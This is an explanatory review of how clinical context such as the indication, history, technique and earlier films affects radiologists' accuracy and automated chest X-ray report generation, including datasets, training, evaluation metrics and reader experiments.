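# Clinical context in automated radiology reporting: how indication, history and technique change report accuracy

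## What a radiology report contains and what the radiologist knows before writing it

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical imaging) records what an X-ray or scan shows and what it probably means for the patient. The report goes to the doctor or other clinician who requested the examination, known as the referrer, and stays in the patient's record. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) describes the report as a formal opinion with legal weight and traces its origins to a letter of May 1896, in which William J. Morton of New York told a colleague what he saw on an abdominal film and noted that there were no kidney stones.

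Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built report-writing models, which are generative AI models that write radiology reports from medical images. Most of this work concerns the chest X-ray, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) call the most common imaging study in the world in *MIMIC-CXR*. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually knows why the referrer requested it, something about the patient's illness, how the radiographer took the image and what earlier images showed. Clinical context means everything the radiologist has besides the current image. Many report-writing models have used only the image.

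### From request to signed report

Suppose a seventy-year-old man is in hospital with a fever and a cough. A surgeon put a drain into the right side of his chest last week. His doctor suspects pneumonia and requests a chest X-ray with the note "fever and cough, rule out pneumonia". That note is the indication, the stated reason for the scan. The drain is part of the clinical history, which is what the doctor knows about the patient's past and present illness, treatment and operations. In *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) also count medications, allergies, the suspected diagnosis and the question the scan should answer as clinical information.

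Professional bodies expect the referrer to supply all this, but many requests contain less than they ask for. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) states that British law requires referrers to give an adequate and accurate history and a clear question. In the United States, the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, calls for pertinent signs and symptoms and adds that a specific question can help.

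Someone in the radiology department then vets the request, which includes checking that it contains a question the test could reasonably answer. For tests using radiation, UK law reserves the vetting decision for a human, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025). Castillo and colleagues explain that in Australia the request may go first to the radiographer, who takes the images and passes them to the radiologist with the request, or first to the radiologist, who chooses how to do the scan. Either way, the radiologist can consult the request while reading the images.

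A patient who can stand usually faces the detector while the beam passes through from back to front, producing a posteroanterior (PA) film. The radiographer often takes a second view from the side. The man with the fever is too ill to stand, so the radiographer wheels a portable machine to his bed and takes a front-to-back, or anteroposterior (AP), film.

The radiologist opens the film at a workstation. At the Boston hospital that Johnson and colleagues describe, radiologists have a short text giving the patient's underlying condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier imaging. They can view old and new films side by side, and they dictate the report into voice-recognition software as they read. The Royal College of Radiologists wants earlier images and reports to appear automatically when the radiologist opens a new film. A trainee's report may go out as provisional until a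 senior colleague checks it. Once the author signs off the final version, the report counts as complete and goes back to the ward.

### What each section is for

The report on the man's chest X-ray would probably open with the indication or history, which hospitals often merge in one line. This part sets the clinical question that the rest of the report has to answer. The Royal College of Radiologists says the conclusion should answer that question directly, and the American College of Radiology says the report should state anything that prevents an answer. The British standard also calls for the report to include the clinical details, preferably in the referrer's own words, because missing or misleading details can lead to a wrong interpretation and a later reviewer may need to see them.

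The indication also determines how much the radiologist needs to write about absent findings. A negative mention is a statement that a condition is absent, such as "no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall). Brady cites a 1995 survey of 100 referring doctors who compared different reports of the same normal chest X-ray. They were content with the single word "normal" if the patient had no chest symptoms, but wanted descriptive detail if the patient did. In a later survey, half of the referring clinicians thought that a radiologist who did not mention a feature might not have looked at it. However, the British standard warns that lists of irrelevant negatives weaken a report. Which negatives are relevant depends largely on why the patient was imaged, which is hard to tell from the image.

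Technique records how the radiographer took the images: the views, the patient's position, and any contrast material. On a chest X-ray, its most familiar use is in judging heart size. Radiologists use the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by that of the chest, and a common rule treats anything over 50% as enlarged. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* lists three reasons for care with a bedside AP (front-to-back) film. The heart lies near the front of the chest, so its shadow is wider than on a PA (back-to-front) film. The X-ray tube is also closer than the 180 to 200 cm usual for a PA film, which magnifies the shadow further. And a very sick patient often cannot take or hold a full breath. According to *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, the ratio is reliable only on an upright PA film, and even in general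 it correlates only weakly with heart-chamber enlargement on MRI. Knowing that the film is a portable AP one lets a reader discount a large-looking heart instead of reporting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) that the patient may not have.

The comparison section names the earlier scans the radiologist consulted, which allow the report to describe findings as "new", "larger" or "unchanged". Those words can decide the diagnosis. A white patch at the base of the lung that appeared since last week suggests pneumonia, while one that has looked the same for two years is more likely a scar. The section is usually terse. In one case from *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), it reads "Prior imaging at an unspecified time". This line shows that an earlier film exists but not what was on it, so giving a model the comparison section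 provides much less information than giving it the earlier film or its report.

The findings section contains the detailed observations, and the impression (also called the "conclusion" or "opinion") gives the radiologist's short interpretation of them. Both standards allow a brief report to omit a separate impression. In the case from Kang and colleagues, the patient was a man on a ventilator with kidney failure, a replaced heart valve, a pacemaker and a bloodstream infection. The impression listed a worsened opacity at the base of the left lung, possibly partial lung collapse or inflammation "in the appropriate clinical context", and a mild improvement in the blood vessels of the lungs. Both items describe change, and the first also depends on the patient's history.

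### The two public archives

Most of the research uses two collections of chest X-rays and their reports. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies (a study is all the images that share one report) of 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson and colleagues collected every chest X-ray taken between 2011 and 2016 of patients who had at least one in the emergency department during that period. About two thirds of the images come from standard two-view examinations and a third from portable AP ones. To protect privacy, the team replaced names and dates in the reports with underscores but kept the order of each patient's studies.

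MIMIC-CXR also leaves out a block of clinical information that the hospital's software had copied into each report from the patient record, and keeps the part that the radiologist wrote. The dataset therefore includes an indication only if it appears in the radiologist's own text, and its reports can contain less clinical information than the radiologist had on screen when reading the film.

CheXpert Plus comes from Stanford. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, added the reports to an existing image collection, for a total of 223,228 images, 187,711 reports and 64,725 patients. They numbered each patient's studies in order of date so that models could use earlier ones. The Stanford radiologists did not name their sections consistently, and the coverage is patchy:

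| Section in CheXpert Plus | Reports that have it | Share of reports | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | 116,231 | 62% | 14 |
| History | 30,865 | 16% | 12 |
| Technique | 9,173 | 5% | 10 |
| Comparison | 178,893 | 95% | 8 |
| Findings | 47,328 | 25% | 90 |
| Impression | 187,575 | 99.9% | 66 |

A token is a word or a piece of one. Chambon and colleagues define "clinical history" and "history" almost identically, as the reasons the provider gave for the examination. The 5% for technique makes the gap look larger than it is, because a separate line naming the examination ("chest 1 view") often gives some of the same information. Still, the typical history is only about a dozen words long, and three quarters of the reports have no findings section for a model to learn from.

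### How a report-writing model learns

A report-writing model learns from the images in each study paired with the report a radiologist wrote about them. MAIRA-2 (Bannur, Bouzid et al., 2024), a chest X-ray model from Microsoft trained on 510,848 examples, has the usual design. Software cuts each image into 1,369 small squares, and an image encoder, a network already trained on chest X-rays, turns each square into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the report one token at a time.

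During training, the model sees the images and the first part of the radiologist's report and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the radiologist used, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The training procedure averages this penalty over the report, adjusts the model to lower it, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands of reports. The penalty is calculated the same way whether a word describes the images or came from the request form or last week's X-ray. If the radiologist wrote "worsened", the model is penalised for giving that word a low probability, even if it had no earlier X-ray to compare.

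Models that use context take it as additional input. MAIRA-2 can take the current frontal and side views, the previous frontal film and its report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections, with "N/A" in place of any missing section. Kang and colleagues observe that most systems have overlooked this material. Early systems joined an image network to a text generator and treated reporting as turning an image into text, and benchmarks often did the same. For example, Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, pooled the two archives to create one task that generates findings from X-rays and another that generates the impression from X-rays, although their report format has headings for history, technique and comparison.

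Training data can also lack clinical context. Only about a quarter of MAIRA-2's training examples came with an earlier study, and one of its sources, the Spanish archive PadChest, lacked the indication, technique and comparison sections. Extra images also take more computing to process, so Kang and colleagues, who set out to supply as much context as possible, included only the two most recent earlier studies.

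### How researchers score a generated report

Nearly every score compares the generated report with the reference report, which is the radiologist's original. Common measures are precision, recall and F1. Suppose the radiologist's report on the feverish man lists consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a support device, the drain. The model's report lists consolidation, pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and edema (fluid in the lung tissue). Two of the model's four findings match the radiologist's, so its precision is 2/4, or 0.50. It includes two of the radiologist's three findings, so its recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.57. If the model had been given the information that the film was portable and had left out cardiomegaly, precision and F1 would both have risen to 0.67.

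CheXbert F1 measures whether a generated report names the right conditions. The CheXbert program labels the generated and reference reports, and the score compares the two sets of labels. The program marks 14 observations (12 kinds of abnormality, support devices and "no finding") as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, except that "no finding" can only be positive or blank. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, trained it first on the output of an older rule-based program and then on reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, the program agreed with expert labels almost as well as a radiologist did (0.798 against 0.805).

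Researchers compute CheXbert F1 over a whole test set, either for all 14 observations or for five: atelectasis (partial lung collapse), cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. A micro average pools every decision, so common conditions dominate. A macro average is the plain mean of the conditions' F1 scores, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. *CCS* (2026) weights each condition's F1 by how often the condition occurs. Two papers' CheXbert figures are comparable only if they made the same choices.

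RadGraph F1 is more detailed. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for turning a report into a network of terms and links. A term is either a body part or an observation, and an observation can be definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A link shows that one term modifies another, is located at it, or suggests it. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes RadGraph F1 as the average of two F1 scores, one for terms that match in wording and type and one for links that match in both ends and type.

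If the reference report contains "small right pleural effusion" and the generated report contains "small left pleural effusion", a natural reading gives four terms and three links in each. Three terms match (0.75) and two links match (0.67), so the pair's RadGraph score is the average, 0.71. CheXbert marks pleural effusion as positive in both and does not detect the difference. RadGraph is also limited for studying clinical context, because Jain and colleagues designed it for the findings and impression sections and deliberately left out history and comparison. Some variants of the score are stricter about links than others.

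Bannur and colleagues developed RadFact alongside MAIRA-2. It uses a large language model to check whether the reference report supports each generated sentence. The share of supported sentences is called logical precision, and it falls when a model adds unsupported statements. Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that the generated report supports, and it falls when a model leaves things out. On MIMIC-CXR, MAIRA-2's logical precision was 52.9%.

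F1-SRR-BERT scores structured reports, which list findings as bullet points under fixed headings such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular". Delbrouck and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1.2 million single sentences and impression items to recognise 55 labels, or 25 broader ones, and mark each as present, absent or uncertain. The score is the F1 between the classifier's labels for the generated report and those for the reference report. The four models they tested on impressions scored between 39 and 51 out of 100, which gives some idea of how large a gain of a few points is.

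Word-overlap scores are the oldest and take no account of medicine. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words and penalises reports that are too short. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. "There is a pleural effusion" and "there is no pleural effusion" share four of their five words in order, so they score 0.8 despite contradicting each other. METEOR aligns the words of the two texts and combines precision and recall. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can count as matches.

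Some papers add composite or error-counting measures. RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1 into one number, and lower is better. GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the sum of matched findings and clinically significant errors, so a report with six matches and two such errors scores 0.75. Older scores remain in use. For example, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) reports CheXbert, RadGraph, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L alongside GREEN and F1-SRR-BERT.

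## Experiments in which radiologists read images with and without clinical information

Researchers have tested whether a patient's history helps radiologists since at least 1963, when Schreiber had 11 readers interpret the same 100 chest X-rays twice, four months apart. Castillo and colleagues report that the readers were significantly more accurate when they had the history. Most later experiments are similar. Radiologists read a set of images knowing little more than each patient's age and sex, then read the same images weeks or months later with the history or the indication. The researchers compare both sets of readings with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, later scans or the joint opinion of senior radiologists.

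These experiments mostly use three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the reader correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader correctly clears. A radiologist who becomes more suspicious of every film will gain sensitivity and lose specificity without getting better at telling abnormal films from normal ones. To separate added suspicion from better reading, many researchers ask for a suspicion rating on each film and calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal film a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

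### What the reviews found

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, collected 16 articles in which the same readers read the same tests with and without clinical information, under otherwise identical conditions. Clinical information improved accuracy overall, and no article reported a significant loss. The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' real information than in the six that used plausible histories invented by the experimenters. This is a reason to give less weight to the largest gains reported in this literature, since an invented history usually contains the relevant clue and a real one may not.

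Castillo and colleagues searched for newer work in 2019 and included 20 studies, 16 of which measured accuracy. They concluded that clinical information makes reports more accurate and more relevant to the referrer's question, makes radiologists more confident, and hardly affects reading time. They gave the studies a median quality score of 4 out of 9, and only one study had a control group.

Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney published a third review in *Academic Radiology* (2022). According to Stempniak, in *Having a patient's detailed clinical history improves radiologists' diagnostic imaging interpretation*, they started with 85,733 papers and kept 22 that had a reference standard and a crossover design, in which each reader works both with and without the clinical history. History improved every reported measure in 15 of the 22 and reduced performance in one. But in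 the more recent analyses, which accounted for an abnormality's location and allowed for several in one image, sensitivity rose, specificity fell, and overall performance did not change significantly.

The newer analyses deserve more weight than their number suggests. If a study scores only whether a film is called abnormal, a radiologist who misses a tumour but reports a harmless shadow elsewhere as abnormal gets full credit. Scoring by location removes that credit. The three reviews also cover overlapping decades of research, so they are not independent confirmations. Counting studies gives an experiment with seven films the same weight as one with hundreds.

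### When the history tells the reader where to look

The table lists seven of the repeat-reading experiments in Castillo and colleagues' review.

| Images | Number of cases | Readers | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1963 | 100 | 11 | Clinical history | Significantly more correct readings |
| Head CT, 1983 | 89 | 4 | Everything known when the doctor requested the scan | Accuracy up 3.3% |
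| Chest X-rays, 1990 | 247 | 5 | Clinical history | No significant difference |
| Various X-rays, 1992 | 109 | 8 | Request and patient's chart | AUC from 0.75 to 0.84 |
| X-rays of injured limbs, 1992 | 50 | 7 | Exact site of the symptoms | Accuracy from 72% to 80% |
| Head CT for stroke, 1996 | 45 | 6 | Which side of the body was weak | No significant difference |
| Foot X-rays, 2014 | 226 | 7 | Drawing that marks the painful spot | Sensitivity from 67% to 73% |

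The limb and foot experiments are the easiest to interpret. In the limb experiment, Rickett, Finlay and Jagger first gave readers a simple description such as "injured hand", and later told them exactly where it hurt. Correct readings rose from 253 to 281 out of 350. Six of the seven readers improved, and all seven missed fewer injuries. In the foot experiment, Sarwar's team added a drawing of the painful spot to the written history. Sensitivity for subtle fractures rose six percentage points, while specificity stayed about the same (93% and 94%). The average reading took 50 seconds instead of 53. The readers didn't call more healthy feet broken, so the drawing seems to have helped them find fractures they would otherwise have missed.

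Abnormalities can be hard to find on a film because it contains far more detail than anyone examines closely. A useful history shortens the search, which may also explain the results of a 1988 experiment by Berbaum's group. Six readers looked at 44 chest X-rays with and without a tentative diagnosis. The diagnosis helped them detect complex lesions but not simple nodules, which are presumably easier to recognise once seen, whatever the history.

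The same account would explain at least one of the null results. In the 1990 chest X-ray experiment, Cooperstein's team found no change in how well readers detected interstitial disease (disease of the lung's supporting tissue), lung nodules or pneumothorax. Readers took about 6.5 seconds longer per film when they had the histories. Castillo and colleagues point out that this team's criteria for clinical information were general enough to fit any examination. A reader who knows only that the patient has a cough has little idea which part of the lung to search. In the 1992 experiment with various X-rays, by contrast, Song's team gave readers the patient's chart as well as the original request, and the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.84.

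The 1996 stroke result is harder to explain this way, because the side of the weakness is a precise clue to which half of the brain is damaged. But the readers already knew that every scan came from a stroke patient, so they had most of the relevant history. They also read the scans twice, only half an hour apart.

### Larger tests with fuller histories

Cancer scans are a more demanding test because a CT scan of the chest and abdomen has hundreds of places to look. Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, showed such scans from 84 patients to three radiologists in Dresden. Sixty-four patients had one of seven types of cancer, and 20 had no cancer. The radiologists first read all the scans without clinical information. At least three months later, they read them again in a different order, with the details from the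 original request. The researchers removed any suspected diagnosis from those details to avoid giving away the answer.

Accuracy in finding the primary tumour (the place where the cancer began) rose from 77% to 87%. Specificity went up too, from 92% to 98%. The gains differed by experience:

| Reader's CT experience | Accuracy without information | Accuracy with information |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 85% | 92% |
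| 10 years | 77% | 83% |
| 1 year | 70% | 86% |

Only the trainee's gain was statistically significant on its own. With history, the trainee performed about as well as the colleague with ten years' experience. Experienced readers may have learned to search thoroughly without a prompt, but one trainee is weak evidence for this. The effect also depended on the type of cancer, with correct detection rising from 63% to 89% for lung cancers and falling from 74% to 70% for liver cancers, a drop well within chance. The readers also found more metastases (tumours that have spread from the primary one) with the history, but there were too few of these for the difference to be significant.

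In the largest experiment, economists and computer scientists set out to find whether radiologists have useful information that an AI system lacks (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). They recruited 227 professional radiologists through remote-reading companies. Each radiologist read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI system's predictions, the image with the clinical history, and the image with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's indication and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The reference standard was the combined judgement of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience.

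Access to the history improved the radiologists' diagnostic quality on average, but access to the AI predictions did not, even though the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The improvement from the history is good evidence that it has information a reader can't get from the film. The design is also much stronger than that of most older experiments. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, describe a part of the experiment with 140 radiologists and 324 cases. Of these radiologists, 107 never saw the same patient twice, so memory could not have affected their readings, and the other 33 read 60 patients under all four conditions. The order of the conditions was random, and the researchers left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.

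### Whether the report answers the question

Accuracy in these experiments means finding a listed abnormality, but a report can also fail by leaving out what the referrer wanted to know. The indication has its largest effects on these omissions. In 2012, Cohen and Ellett studied abdominal X-rays of children, some of whom had a newly placed nasogastric tube (a feeding tube that runs through the nose to the stomach). A misplaced tube can be dangerous, so the film is taken to check the position of its tip. Reports gave the tube's position in 134 of 141 cases (95%) when the request asked about it, compared with 4 of 13 (31%) when the request didn't mention it.

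Aubin's team found an even sharper contrast in 2010 with MRI scans of the neck. Six radiologists read 79 scans. When the request listed only symptoms, none of them described abnormal vertebral arteries, which run through the bones of the neck. When the request asked about the arteries and defined what counted as abnormal, they described them every time. A request this explicit works more as an instruction than as background, so the experiment's design partly explains the jump from 0% to 100%. Still, the arteries were on the scans both times, and whether the radiologists reported them depended on the text of the request.

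Qureishi's team studied real requests for CT scans of the temporal bone, which houses the ear, before and after a department introduced guidelines on what to write in them. The share of reports that gave a diagnosis or ruled out an important complication rose from 52% to 94%. The study scored highest for quality in Castillo and colleagues' review.

### How a history misleads

In a 1981 experiment, Doubilet and Herman gave readers seven chest X-rays containing eight subtle abnormalities, with either an unrelated history or one that suggested the abnormality. Readers detected 84% of the abnormalities with the suggestive history and 38% otherwise. They also reported nine false positives on these films, all suggested by the history. Readers were finding what the history led them to expect, which was usually there because the experimenters had chosen the films that way.

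Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) removed that advantage. They took 50 children's chest X-rays that were hard to interpret and paired them with histories that did or didn't suggest bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. When a normal but ambiguous X-ray came with a suggestive history, the four radiologists reported significantly more signs of the disease. When the child really had bronchiolitis, the history made no significant difference. So the suggestive histories mostly added errors. Castillo and colleagues record a slight fall in overall performance in their table, but in their text they cite this experiment among those with significant improvements, which makes their overall tally a little too favourable.

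The best-known evidence against giving radiologists histories comes from an experiment in which Joann Elmore and colleagues gave 10 radiologists the mammograms of 100 women twice, five months apart (University of Washington, 1996). For half of the women, the radiologists saw a detailed history the first time and only the woman's age the second time. For the other half, they saw these in the reverse order. The radiologists didn't know that they were seeing the same films again or what the researchers were measuring.

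Elmore's team called a history "alerting" if the woman had reported a problem such as a lump or nipple discharge, or had breast cancer in the family, and "non-alerting" otherwise. An alerting history led radiologists to recommend more work-ups (further tests) for women without cancer, and a non-alerting history led them to recommend fewer for women with cancer. The histories did not change the radiologists' overall accuracy.

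Elmore said at the time that radiologists were "much less accurate" with the history, but the university's own summary calls the effect small, which seems closer to the evidence. Part of the effect is also not clearly a mistake. A lump makes cancer more likely, so a sensible radiologist will send more women with lumps for tests, including some who turn out to be healthy. Looking only at women without cancer counts these extra tests but not any extra cancers found. The false reassurance in women with cancer is more worrying, because most women who attend screening have no symptoms, so their histories will usually be non-alerting.

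Elmore's team also showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their earlier diagnosis and one of the ten changed a recommendation about biopsy. Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings even when nothing has changed, so some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, and five cases are very few. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that a false history affects a radiologist's diagnosis more easily than the recommendation about biopsy.

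Real requests can be wrong too. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) had radiologists report 50 CT scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then showed them the request. Nineteen of 100 reports changed, and ten of those became more accurate. In five cases the request contained incorrect information, and three of these reports got worse. The net effect of a history therefore depends on how often it is right. Few of these experiments measured this, and Loy and Irwig asked future researchers to report it.

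### The pull of a colleague's opinion

Clinical context includes earlier reports, which contain another radiologist's conclusion as well as facts about the patient. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested how strongly such a conclusion can affect a reader. Before showing radiologists a mammogram, they gave them a random number and said it was a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologists entered their own initial estimate, looked at the mammogram and then gave a final estimate.

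In the first part, 12 radiologists' initial estimates correlated strongly with the random number (0.68), and whether the woman had cancer made no detectable difference to their final estimates. In the second part, 15 radiologists read some mammograms with the supposed estimate and some without. Their AUC was 0.71 without it and 0.48 with it, which is no better than guessing.

The effect is probably weaker in a hospital. The researchers tested volunteers who had a few minutes to spare at a conference, showed some mammograms for only a fifth of a second, and put nobody's health at stake. A real colleague's estimate would also normally be informative, so deferring to it would often be right. Still, the experiment shows that experienced readers can give more weight to a confident estimate from a supposed colleague than to the mammogram itself.

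*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review, uses a case to illustrate overreliance on previous reports, though one case can't show how common the problem is. In 2015, a radiologist judged small calcium deposits in a 43-year-old woman's right breast to be benign. In 2020, a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly increased and looked suspicious. A biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer.

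### What the designs can and cannot establish

Radiologists who read the same film twice may remember it, but there is little evidence that this matters. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Bias in imaging studies*, found only one study of the question. In that study, eight radiologists read difficult mammograms, including some they had previously interpreted in the clinic. They did no better or worse on those, and seven of the eight did not remember having seen any of them.

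The order of the readings is a bigger concern. In Schön and colleagues' experiment, the reading without information always came first. By the second round the radiologists had practised on the same 84 patients and knew how the test worked, and any benefit from this would look like a benefit from the history. Elmore's team avoided the problem by reversing the order for half the women. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* reports that 22.1% of 68 imaging studies open to this kind of bias did not order the conditions to reduce it. Agarwal and colleagues checked for order effects and found none on diagnostic quality, although readers got faster with practice.

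Some studies compare scans from different patients instead of having radiologists reread the same scans. Mullins's team found in 2002 that radiologists detected strokes on head CT with 52% sensitivity when the request contained relevant clinical information, and 38% when it didn't. But a doctor is more likely to write "stroke" on the request when the signs are obvious, and obvious strokes may also be easier to see on the scan, so the 14-point gap probably overstates the effect of the clinical information.

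Researchers also fill their test sets with sick patients, because a realistic sample would need thousands of films to include enough disease. About three quarters of Schön and colleagues' patients had cancer. When a history raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, as in the newer studies that Yapp's team reviewed, the proportion of sick patients can determine whether accuracy improves or falls. Suppose a history raises sensitivity by 10 points and lowers specificity by 5. In a test set of 1,000 films, half of them abnormal, readers catch 50 more abnormalities and raise 25 more false alarms, so accuracy improves. If only 50 of the films are abnormal, they catch 5 more abnormalities and raise about 48 more false alarms, so accuracy falls.

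A high share of abnormal cases in a test set may also change how people read. Boone and colleagues found only three studies of this. In one, six radiologists looked for blood clots in the lung's arteries, and their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share of abnormal cases rose from 20% to 60%. In the other two, with 14 readers and abnormal cases making up 2% to 28% of the films, accuracy did not change significantly. In another study they reviewed, 27 radiologists read mammograms with higher sensitivity and specificity in routine practice than in the laboratory. Test conditions probably affect the size of these results, but no one has measured this effect well.

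Most of the experiments had few readers. The studies in Castillo and colleagues' review had between one and 11 each, so a single unusual reader could shift the average. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is the exception, and the main reason to trust the older work is that this experiment found an effect in the same direction.

Studies can overstate the benefit of giving readers clinical information if the patient's doctor already has that information. Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, studied women with breast symptoms who had both a mammogram and an ultrasound scan. Ultrasound readings had an AUC 4.6% higher when the reader could see the mammogram. However, the woman's doctor will have the mammogram result anyway, so part of the apparent improvement only repeats information from the mammogram. A fairer test measures the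 accuracy of the mammogram and ultrasound combined, and compares the results when the ultrasound reader could and could not see the mammogram. On this test, the difference was much smaller.

The same argument applies to the history on a request form. If a doctor writes "fever and cough, rule out pneumonia" and the radiologist leans towards pneumonia because of the fever, the doctor may take the report as independent confirmation and so count the fever twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made a similar mistake, treating the AI system's predictions and their own judgement as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same X-ray. Most experiments in this literature score only the radiologist's reading, so they can't detect this double counting, and the gains they report probably somewhat overstate the benefit to the patient.

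### Whether to read the image before the history

Elmore's team proposed that radiologists form a preliminary impression of the mammogram before reading the history. They still wanted the history to be available, especially for women with a lump, because it helps in choosing extra views. Their experiment compared readings with and without a history, so it did not test this advice.

Berbaum's group did test something close to it in 1994. Nine readers looked at 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children under three conditions, with at least four months between readings:

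| When the reader received the history | AUC |
|---|---|
| Before looking at the film | 0.745 |
| After looking at the film | 0.693 |
| Never | 0.675 |

Readers did significantly better when they received the history before the images than when they received it afterwards or not at all. The difference between the last two conditions was small enough to be chance. This fits the idea that the history helps mainly by directing the search, which it can't do once the reader has finished looking. Castillo and colleagues concluded that getting referrers to write better requests would do more good than having radiologists check the patient's notes afterwards.

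This is the best evidence against reading the image first, but it doesn't fully address Elmore's concern. Berbaum's group measured how well readers detected abnormalities, while Elmore's team was worried about needless tests in healthy women and false reassurance in women with cancer. Reading the image first could reduce those errors and still lead readers to miss some abnormalities. The CT experiment by Leslie, Jones and Goddard also supports reading the image first to some extent. Their readers saw the request only after a first reading, and most of the changes they then made were improvements.

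Published advice is mixed on when radiologists should look at the history and earlier scans. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* suggests that radiologists consider judging the current scan before opening earlier ones, and note in the report if the earlier scans change their interpretation. *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (2021) recommends that everyone who reports these films have a strategy for when to look at the history. A table of biases in *Let us talk about mistakes* advises radiologists to make their own interpretation before reading other people's, to avoid repeating an earlier error. To counter anchoring, the excessive influence of a first impression, it advises them to look at all the available findings before making a diagnosis. To follow both pieces of advice, a radiologist would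 have to read the film, then the notes, and then the film again before deciding.

The experiments suggest that the best time to give readers clinical information depends on its type. Facts that point to a place, such as the site of the pain or the presence of a new tube, are most useful before the search begins. In the fracture studies, such facts helped readers find more with little or no loss of specificity. The referrer's question is also most useful before the search, because radiologists often leave out what no one has asked about. An earlier radiologist's conclusion may be better held back until the reader has formed a view, given how far a made-up one shifted the readers in Branch and colleagues' experiment. Symptoms and family history are harder to place, since they direct the search and also change how suspicious the reader is.

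## Why a missing input turns into a repeated error

The radiologists in these experiments knew when they were reading without a history. By contrast, a report-writing model trained on images alone learns to imitate reports whose authors had the request, the notes and often the earlier films. As a result, it makes the same errors at much the same rate regardless of the patient.

### Copying an author who knew more

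*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a normal chest X-ray, which could be reported as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" or "No radiographic evidence for pneumonia". Both are good reports, and nothing in the image favors either one. A radiologist chooses the second because the request mentioned pneumonia.

Let x stand for the image, c for the clinical context and y for the report. Given the film and the context, a radiologist writes each possible report with some probability, p(y | x, c). A model that never receives c can only learn how often radiologists wrote each report across all the patients whose films look like this one:

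p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) × p(c | x)

The sum runs over every context a patient might have. Each term is the probability that the radiologist writes y in that context, weighted by how common the context is among patients with such a film.

A small calculation shows why training leads to this average. Suppose that, among films that look alike, radiologists included a certain sentence in 30% of their reports. If the model gives the sentence a probability q, its average penalty is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q). The penalty is 0.76 at q = 0.1, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.61 at q = 0.3, where it is lowest. So training pushes the model toward the archive's rate, even if the sentence was right for a particular 30% of patients and wrong for everyone else.

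Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general version for programs that learn by copying a better-informed expert. The program learns the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the program can't see. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there, but the agent copying it sees only the few squares around it. When neither end is in view, half of the expert's demonstrations go left and half go right, so the agent learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. A better plan with the same limited view would be to pick an end, walk to it, and turn back if the goal wasn't there. Copying never produces that plan because the expert already knows where the goal is and never needs to search.

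A radiologist without the earlier film would do best to describe the shadow without saying whether it has changed. But radiologists who had the earlier film often wrote about change, so a model trained to copy their reports without seeing that film learns to write "unchanged" in some reports and "new" in others.

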